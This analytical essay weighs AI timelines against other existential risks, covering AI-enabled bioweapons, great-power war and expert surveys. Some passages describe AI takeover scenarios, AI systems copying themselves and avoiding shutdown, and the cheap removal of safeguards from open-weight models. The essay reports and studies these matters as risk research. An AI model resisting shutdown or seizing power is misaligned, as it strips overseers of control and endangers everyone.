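The state risks add up to only about 0.003% a year. If these were the only dangers, McAleese says, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk. But the step risks come to about 8% per century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could help humanity survive the other transitions.

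All these inputs are guesses, and McAleese calls his own very uncertain. His classification of engineered pandemics as a step risk is also questionable. He chose it because a new technology makes them possible, but the danger continues after the technology exists. If thousands of people can make a deadly virus, they have another chance to do it every year. The figure of 0.003% therefore leaves out one of the dangers most likely to accumulate. If we add the step risks and spread the total evenly over the century, it comes to about 0.09% a year.

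### How much other risk would make waiting a mistake?

McAleese argues that humanity should develop superintelligence faster if each year without it adds more than about 1% to other risks, because a year of alignment research takes about 1% off the risk from AI. This comparison makes waiting look worse than it is, because in his model, AI would have destroyed the world anyway in half of the cases where a pandemic destroyed it during the delay.

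Multiplying the chances of survival is more accurate. If people build superintelligence now, the chance of survival is 0.50. If they wait a year and other risk is 2%, it is 0.51 × 0.98, which is also about 0.50. The break-even point is therefore about 2% a year, twice McAleese's figure. It gets closer to his figure as AI becomes safer, and is about 1.1% once AI risk has fallen to 10%.

The next table shows the total risk after a ten-year delay. Building superintelligence immediately would carry a 50% risk. The last column assumes that alignment research progresses much more slowly than McAleese expects.

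| Other risk per year | Total risk if research removes 1 point a year | Total risk if research removes 0.2 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 41% | 49% |
| 1% | 46% | 53% |
| 2% | 51% | 58% |

At McAleese's rate of progress, the delay helps a lot in the first row and a little in the second, but does slight harm in the third. If research is only a fifth as fast, the delay barely helps even when other risk is very low.

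A reader commenting on *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* doubted that progress would be steady, since reducing the risk from 50% to 49% is probably much easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%. McAleese replied that a growing number of researchers might make up for this, but also added a curve on which risk falls exponentially.

The best time to stop waiting depends heavily on how AI risk falls over time. If it falls by a tenth each year, from 50% to 45% and then to 40.5%, and other risk is 2% a year, it is best to wait about ten years, until AI risk is about 17%. If other risk is 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 37 years, until AI risk is about 1%. So a 2% annual risk from other dangers can justify a ten-year wait if alignment research makes most of its progress early, but not if progress is as steady as McAleese assumes.

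The same reader questioned the assumption that an aligned superintelligence would end all other existential risk. If it removed only half of that risk, people would face the other half whether they waited or not, so waiting would be less harmful than it appears in the table.

The answer also depends on whose interests count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. When he posted the paper online, he explained that he had set aside the question of which date minimises existential risk. Someone who also cares about future generations could accept his analysis and still want to wait much longer.

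### Can AI turn a novice into an attacker?

The risk of an engineered pandemic will probably change from year to year, because it depends on how many people could make a dangerous pathogen, how many of them want to, and how good the defences are. If ten times as many people could make one, but defences stopped nine out of ten attacks that would once have succeeded, the annual risk would stay the same.

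Biological attacks have been very rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who researches long-term risks, said that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do seldom have the necessary expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI could give them that expertise.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. These tasks resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters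 that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three of these tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI had no significant benefit. But people with AI usually got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success at such a task or more than doubled it.

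So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because newer models are better and people are learning to use them. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build.

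It isn't clear why AI helped so little. Participants rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone. But SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the think tank RAND later analyzed the participants' chats and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models could give more accurate advice, even if they couldn't teach people to handle cells.

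AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On a test of diagnosing problems in virology experiments, leading experts scored 22% on average, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55–61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices scored only about half as high as the models, so they may get more help from AI as they become better at using it. They may also get more if AI becomes able to run laboratory equipment itself.

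There is little laboratory evidence about newer models. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes a trial in which novices used either its new model, Beam, or the Chinese model Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help. But the trial was small, its results included a significant outlier, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

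### How quickly attackers get the best models

An attacker doesn't need access to a company's best model if a similar one is free to download. Anyone can download, run and modify open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra says her team found that some of these models were about as capable as the leading closed ones, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy.

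The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. For hacking, the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Neither figure measures knowledge of biology.

If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, a lag of four to seven months between closed models and publicly available ones could keep the most dangerous abilities from the public for much of the remaining time. The same lag offers very little protection if automation takes until 2045, because anything a closed model can do to help an attacker in 2027 will be available to anyone by 2028 and will remain available for the next seventeen years.

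A treaty that stopped companies from training more capable models would limit how much worse this could get, but it might miss specialised biology models, which need much less computing power. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers used such models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. A cap on large training runs might not stop similar research on more dangerous viruses.

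Defences can spread too. Guerra says getting information is only one small step towards an attack, because the attacker must still obtain materials, build and test the pathogen, and release it. Her team recommends making each stage harder, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for misuse, and getting better at tracing attacks to whoever carried them out. The US has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

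If advanced AI arrives later, Forethought expects more of these protections to be in place, but also more years in which many people could make a biological weapon. Since models can spread within months and defences may take years to build, the annual danger could rise first and fall later. Waiting from 2027 to 2035 might then be riskier than waiting from 2035 to 2045.

### War before or during takeoff

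A long race to superintelligence gives great powers more years in which a crisis could turn into a war. Ord's low figure for nuclear war covers only existential catastrophe, and McAleese points out that a smaller war could also raise the risk from AI. Countries at war, or preparing for one, would find it harder to agree on safety measures and might take more risks to get ahead.

But some of the danger depends on how close superintelligence is, rather than on how many years have passed. Forethought thinks war may be especially likely just before superintelligence arrives. A country might attack a rival's AI projects if it believed the rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This danger might end once one country dominated, or once several countries used AI to negotiate a stable division of power.

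The risk of war might persist after the race to build superintelligence is won. Another commenter on McAleese's work argued that governments whose interests conflicted with an aligned AI's goals would have a strong incentive to go to war against it, which would be especially risky if the AI were only moderately superhuman. McAleese agreed that war could become more likely just before or just after superintelligence arrives.

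A pre-emptive strike makes sense only if the attacker notices the rival's lead in time to do something about it. In a very fast takeoff, the leader might win before anyone else considered war, while a very slow one would give countries more time to make treaties. The most dangerous speed may therefore be in between, when rivals have time to notice the lead and attack but not to negotiate. A lead might be hard to hide even on a short timeline, since foreign governments can also read METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

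Waiting could make war either more or less likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the final approach to superintelligence carries a 5% chance of great-power war, and each year of waiting before it carries a 0.2% chance. If countries wait 18 years and the final approach is just as dangerous, the total chance of war rises from 5% to about 8.4%. If they use the time to negotiate a treaty that reduces the danger of the final approach to 1%, the total falls to about 4.5%.

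Fear of war can do harm even if no war happens. Suppose a government sees a 5% chance each year that a rival will destroy it. In McAleese's model, this is well above the 2% break-even point, so a government that cared only about its own survival would build superintelligence immediately, despite a 50% risk of catastrophe. Humanity as a whole might face far less danger from the rivalry and be much better off waiting.

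### How much risk does waiting add?

Forethought's Mia and Will each estimated the chance of avoiding catastrophes such as pandemics and war over roughly the next century. They included pandemics engineered with AI, wars over AI, and disasters that humanity would survive but that would make the long-term future worse. Their estimates assume that neither AI takeover nor extreme power concentration happens.

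| Chance of avoiding other catastrophes | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Will | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |

Both expect more risk on longer timelines. Will's estimate rises from 1.5% to 4.5% because humanity spends longer in a dangerous period. Mia's rises from 3% to 5%. She calls her numbers "illegible guesses", meaning she weighed the considerations but can't show how they produce these figures.

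Over the 18 years between the short and long cases, waiting adds an average of about 0.12% risk a year in Mia's estimate and 0.17% in Will's. Spreading Ord's figures evenly over a century gives a similar rate of 0.09% a year. This similarity is only weak support for the estimates, because all of these numbers are personal judgements and people in this small field read one another's work.

If the rates are roughly right, waiting is worthwhile in McAleese's model even if a year of alignment research reduces AI risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. At McAleese's rate of progress, a one-year delay would do more harm than good only if the other dangers grew more than ten times as fast as Mia or Will expects. Mia and Will made their estimates in January 2026, a month before Hong and colleagues published the laboratory trial. That trial gives little reason to raise the estimates, but there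 would be reason to raise them if a trial showed newer models helping many novices finish the work.

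## What do numerical estimates and surveys show?

Mia and Will's figures for pandemics and war are one row of a larger Forethought estimate of how good the future would be if AI research became fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045 and AI did not take over. Surveys of other researchers include many more people, but they rarely connect each person's timeline with the catastrophe they fear.

### What Forethought multiplied

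Forethought assumes that almost all the value at stake lies in reaching a near-best future, and that any of four failures would probably make that impossible. Mia and Will each guessed the chance of avoiding each failure, assuming that the world had already avoided AI takeover and every failure higher in the table. They then multiplied these four chances by a fifth, the chance of a near-best future once the world has avoided all four failures. They set this fifth chance to 1 for every date because they had no strong opinion about how it varies.

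| Chance of avoiding each failure (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes, such as pandemics and war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Too few powerful people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
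| **Score, recalculated from the rows above** | **0.210 / 0.044** | **0.275 / 0.068** | **0.157 / 0.042** |
| **Score as published** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.14 / 0.043** |

Mia and Will both give the medium case the highest score, although Mia's scores are about four to five times as high as Will's. Most of that gap comes from the row on values.

Will's score for 2027 is only 0.044, mainly because he doubts that the people in charge would have good enough values. By this measure, even a peaceful and comfortable world is worth almost nothing if the people running it have mediocre values. He thinks a world that avoids AI takeover would have a 79% chance of also avoiding extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes.

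### Rulers' values

The third row covers whether enough powerful people would start with values that careful reflection could turn into the right ones. Leaders who are selfish, malevolent, or care only about their own group wouldn't qualify. Will gives some weight to a very strict standard, which only people already broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism would meet. Utilitarians judge actions by how much they improve everyone's wellbeing.

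If AI arrives early, Mia worries most that people might have only months to decide what a superintelligence should aim for, and could permanently lock in values that are not quite right. If AI arrives late, the greater chance of Chinese dominance lowers both authors' estimates.

This row also includes worlds where power is concentrated, but among more people than Forethought's limit of 20. A world ruled by 100 people passes the test in the first row, but with so few rulers, it is less likely that any of them have good values. Mia thinks such a world is somewhat more likely on very short timelines, because takeoff is rapid, and on very long ones, because China is more likely to dominate.

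### Failures of reflection

People with good values could still lose them, or fail to work out what those values imply. The fourth row includes societies that suppress important ideas and societies where persuasive but false ideas change people's values in ways they would not have endorsed beforehand. Mia worries more about this kind of value drift on long timelines, but she doesn't explain why in detail. One possible reason is that persuasive AI would have decades to influence what people believe.

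The row also includes bargaining failures. Groups with different values might do well by trading with one another, but threats could prevent this, or a majority could ban what a minority values most.

Will and Mia both expect open societies to be better at reflection, and Mia thinks open societies are most likely in the medium case. Will mentions a counterargument, which he credits to Mia, that if false ideas spread very aggressively after AGI, a society might need state control over information to protect itself. That would favour a world dominated by China. This counterargument may be why Will's estimate for the fourth row hardly falls between 2035 and 2045.

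The estimates for this row also depend on the assumption that society has survived without an AI takeover, a coup or a pandemic. A society that managed this through a fast takeoff in 2027 must be unusually competent, so Mia raises her opinion of it. She raises it less for a society that survived until 2045, because a slower takeoff would probably have been easier to handle.

### Checking the arithmetic

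Mia's published score of 0.14 for 2045 is too low, because her four factors (0.75, 0.95, 0.55 and 0.40) multiply to about 0.157. If the factor for rulers' values were 0.50 instead of 0.55, the product would round to 0.14, so one number in the table may be out of date. Will's published score for 2045 is slightly too high, at 0.043 instead of 0.042.

These corrections don't change either author's ranking. Forethought reports that the future is worth 55–90% more in the medium case than in the long one. The recalculated difference is about 75% for Mia, down from 93%, and 62% for Will, up from 58%.

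The figures also don't fully support Forethought's claim that extreme power concentration is the main reason short timelines do worse than medium ones. In both authors' figures, the rows on values and reflection each improve more between 2027 and 2035 than the row on power. Forethought could reply that concentrated power also affects the row on values, since a world with 100 rulers is still very unequal.

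Based on the first two rows alone, the best date would be less than 10% better than the worst. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the other two rows, where Mia's numbers are again guesses. It also depends on how much a merely decent future is worth. If a world that passes the first two tests but fails either of the others is worth half as much as a near-best one, the medium case is only about 20% better than the long case on Mia's figures, instead of 75%.

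Mia and Will warn that they could easily have ranked the short case highest if they had made their guesses on a different day. For example, if Mia raised her last two percentages for 2027 by five points each and lowered the same two for 2035 by five points each, the short case would score 0.251 and the medium case 0.230. Before the exercise, Mia and Will had thought longer timelines would probably come out best. They changed their minds largely because they hadn't fully appreciated how much a later date might favour China.

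### Adding takeover back in

None of these scores includes the risk of AI takeover. To compare the dates overall, we would have to multiply each score by the chance of avoiding takeover. Forethought thinks this chance is quite likely higher on longer timelines but does not estimate it.

Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% if AI arrives in 2027. On Mia's recalculated figures, arrival in 2045 is better overall if the chance of avoiding takeover is then above about 80%. On her published figure, it would have to be above 90%. Will scores the two dates almost equally, so on his figures just over 62% is enough. Someone could therefore accept either author's whole table and still prefer AI to arrive in 2045.

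The estimate has no separate row for gradual disempowerment, so it doesn't show how likely that is at each date. Gradual disempowerment could contribute to several of the failures, for example if people stopped influencing which values guided society.

### Sceptics with a longer horizon

We need estimates from more than two people to find out whether people with different timelines fear different catastrophes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a debate they ran in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were experts on AI risk, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts.

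The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which Rosenberg and colleagues defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. During the project, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The two groups gave similar chances, 88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics, that by 2100 AI would think better than humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over humans as humans now have over other species. The median date was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

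They also gave probabilities for particular outcomes.

| Median estimate by 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large drop in human wellbeing | 2% | 4% |

The last outcome would require people to rate their lives below 4 out of 10 on average. The sceptics thought this was twice as likely as the worried group did, but they thought AI intentionally causing extinction was 600 times less likely.

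This fits the idea that people who expect AI to gain power late worry less about sudden takeover and relatively more about other harms. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose the groups for their disagreement about risk, so their different timelines may not explain their different fears. The sceptics also thought that AI was less likely to develop dangerous goals, that killing everyone would be harder, and that society would respond better. Any of these beliefs would lower their estimate of takeover risk, regardless of when they expected AI to gain power.

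When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics' median rose to 30% and the worried group's to 40%. This question also covered more outcomes, including very low wellbeing and the loss of half the world's population, so the longer horizon explains only part of the sceptics' rise from 0.12%. They put the chance of a drop in wellbeing by 2100 at 4%, more than thirty times their estimate for existential catastrophe by then.

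One question in the debate was whether, by the end of 2030, a group such as METR would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants disagreed about how such a finding would change the risk. One worried participant would have added ten percentage points to a 35% risk because the finding would mean shorter timelines. Another thought it would shorten timelines but also make a good policy response more likely, and couldn't tell which effect would be larger. Some would have worried less, because the tests would have caught the danger in time.

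### How safety researchers divide the risk

A larger survey asked directly about the mechanism. In August 2020, the researchers behind Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was responsible:

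- A single hostile AI quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence, and people lose all influence over the future.
- AI pursues goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want, and people permanently lose some influence.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans much worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

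The answers are shares of the risk, so they don't measure how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. The median for every scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, but respondents disagreed strongly. For each scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less.

Most respondents weren't confident either. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (a random answer) to 6 (complete certainty). Clarke and colleagues also warn that the scenarios may overlap, and describe the results as only "signposts" to what people find plausible.

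The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the first three scenarios, which all involve AI with the wrong goals. But the third is much more like gradual disempowerment than takeover, so this total doesn't measure how many people expected a sudden catastrophe.

In the survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI scenario since starting work in the field. They may have come to expect a slower takeoff, or they may have thought another catastrophe was more likely to happen first. The survey is from before the current generation of AI, and the published results don't break down the answers by timeline.

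### Twenty-four risks over five years

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much newer study, gives all its respondents the same short horizon. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds.

The experts estimated the harm from 24 kinds of risk through late 2030, and each expert assessed only the kinds they knew about. Assuming no additional measures to reduce AI risk, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows the five with the highest expected severity.

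| Risk | Chance of catastrophe within five years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralisation of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between companies or countries | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Catastrophe" has a much weaker meaning in this survey than in the others. It includes anything that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues note that an earlier forecasting tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths and produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% for the probability of such a catastrophe by 2030.

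The experts worried about concentrated power even within five years, so this fear doesn't seem to require a long timeline. But this category is much broader than Forethought's, which covers only cases where fewer than 20 people control the world. It also includes cases where a few companies keep most of the profits from AI.

The experts also estimated the risks if governments and companies made practical, affordable efforts to reduce them. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from competition fell by about ten percentage points, to 7%. For centralised power it fell by about seven points, to 11%, and for inequality and unemployment it also stayed at 11%. These slower social harms may be harder to prevent, but Saeri and colleagues didn't specify which efforts they meant, so the experts may have imagined different ones.

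When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, no risk got a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralised power with 23.5%. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 could choose the same risks as someone who expects it in 2050, but for very different reasons.

### The missing comparison

No published survey appears to report each respondent's timeline and their probability for each catastrophe mechanism. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the same 22 people about both, but mainly compared the two groups' medians. The Forecasting Research Institute has released individual answers to the debate's shorter-term questions in *adversarial-collab*. The Institute says in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that future work could look for schools of thought within each group and find out how those schools' stories affect their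 forecasts.

In a larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023 about the pace and effects of AI progress. A later round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, again asked when AI would reach human level and how good or bad the consequences might be. These samples are large enough to compare respondents who expect human-level AI early with those who expect it late, but respondents' opinions about how bad the consequences will be don't identify what would cause them.

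Even a perfect match between each person's predicted date and their fears wouldn't show that one causes the other, because some people may be inclined to expect both rapid change and disaster. A better survey would ask each person how likely every mechanism would be if AI research were automated in 2027, then ask the same question about 2045. Mia and Will did something like this for power concentration and other catastrophes, but they are only two people, and they didn't estimate takeover.

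### Planning for the date where work matters most

Counting scenarios can't replace such a survey, because people may write about the future in which their work would help most, rather than the one they think is most likely.

Suppose a research team thinks there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early and an 80% chance that it arrives late. If it arrives early, few other people will have worked on preventing AI takeover, so the team's work would reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point. If it arrives late, many others will have helped, so the same work would reduce the risk by only 0.2 points. On average, planning for early arrival reduces the risk by 0.20 points and planning for late arrival by 0.16. The team should therefore plan for early arrival, although it thinks late arrival is four times as likely.

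Forethought's advice could even create a link between dates and dangers in published scenarios. Forethought suggests that work against AI takeover is probably most useful if AI arrives in two to ten years, and that work on improving a future without takeover is most useful if AI arrives in more than ten. Two researchers with identical beliefs could follow this advice, one writing about a takeover in 2028 and the other about a coup in 2045. A reader who collected their scenarios might mistake this division of work for evidence that the date determines the danger.

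There is some evidence that a scenario can get more attention than others without being more likely. Clarke and colleagues noted that the scenario with a single hostile AI had received far more scrutiny than the others, yet the median probability their survey respondents gave it was about the same. The catch-all option for any other scenario got the highest median, at 20%. That isn't surprising, since it covers many possibilities, but most of the scenarios respondents described under it had never appeared in public.
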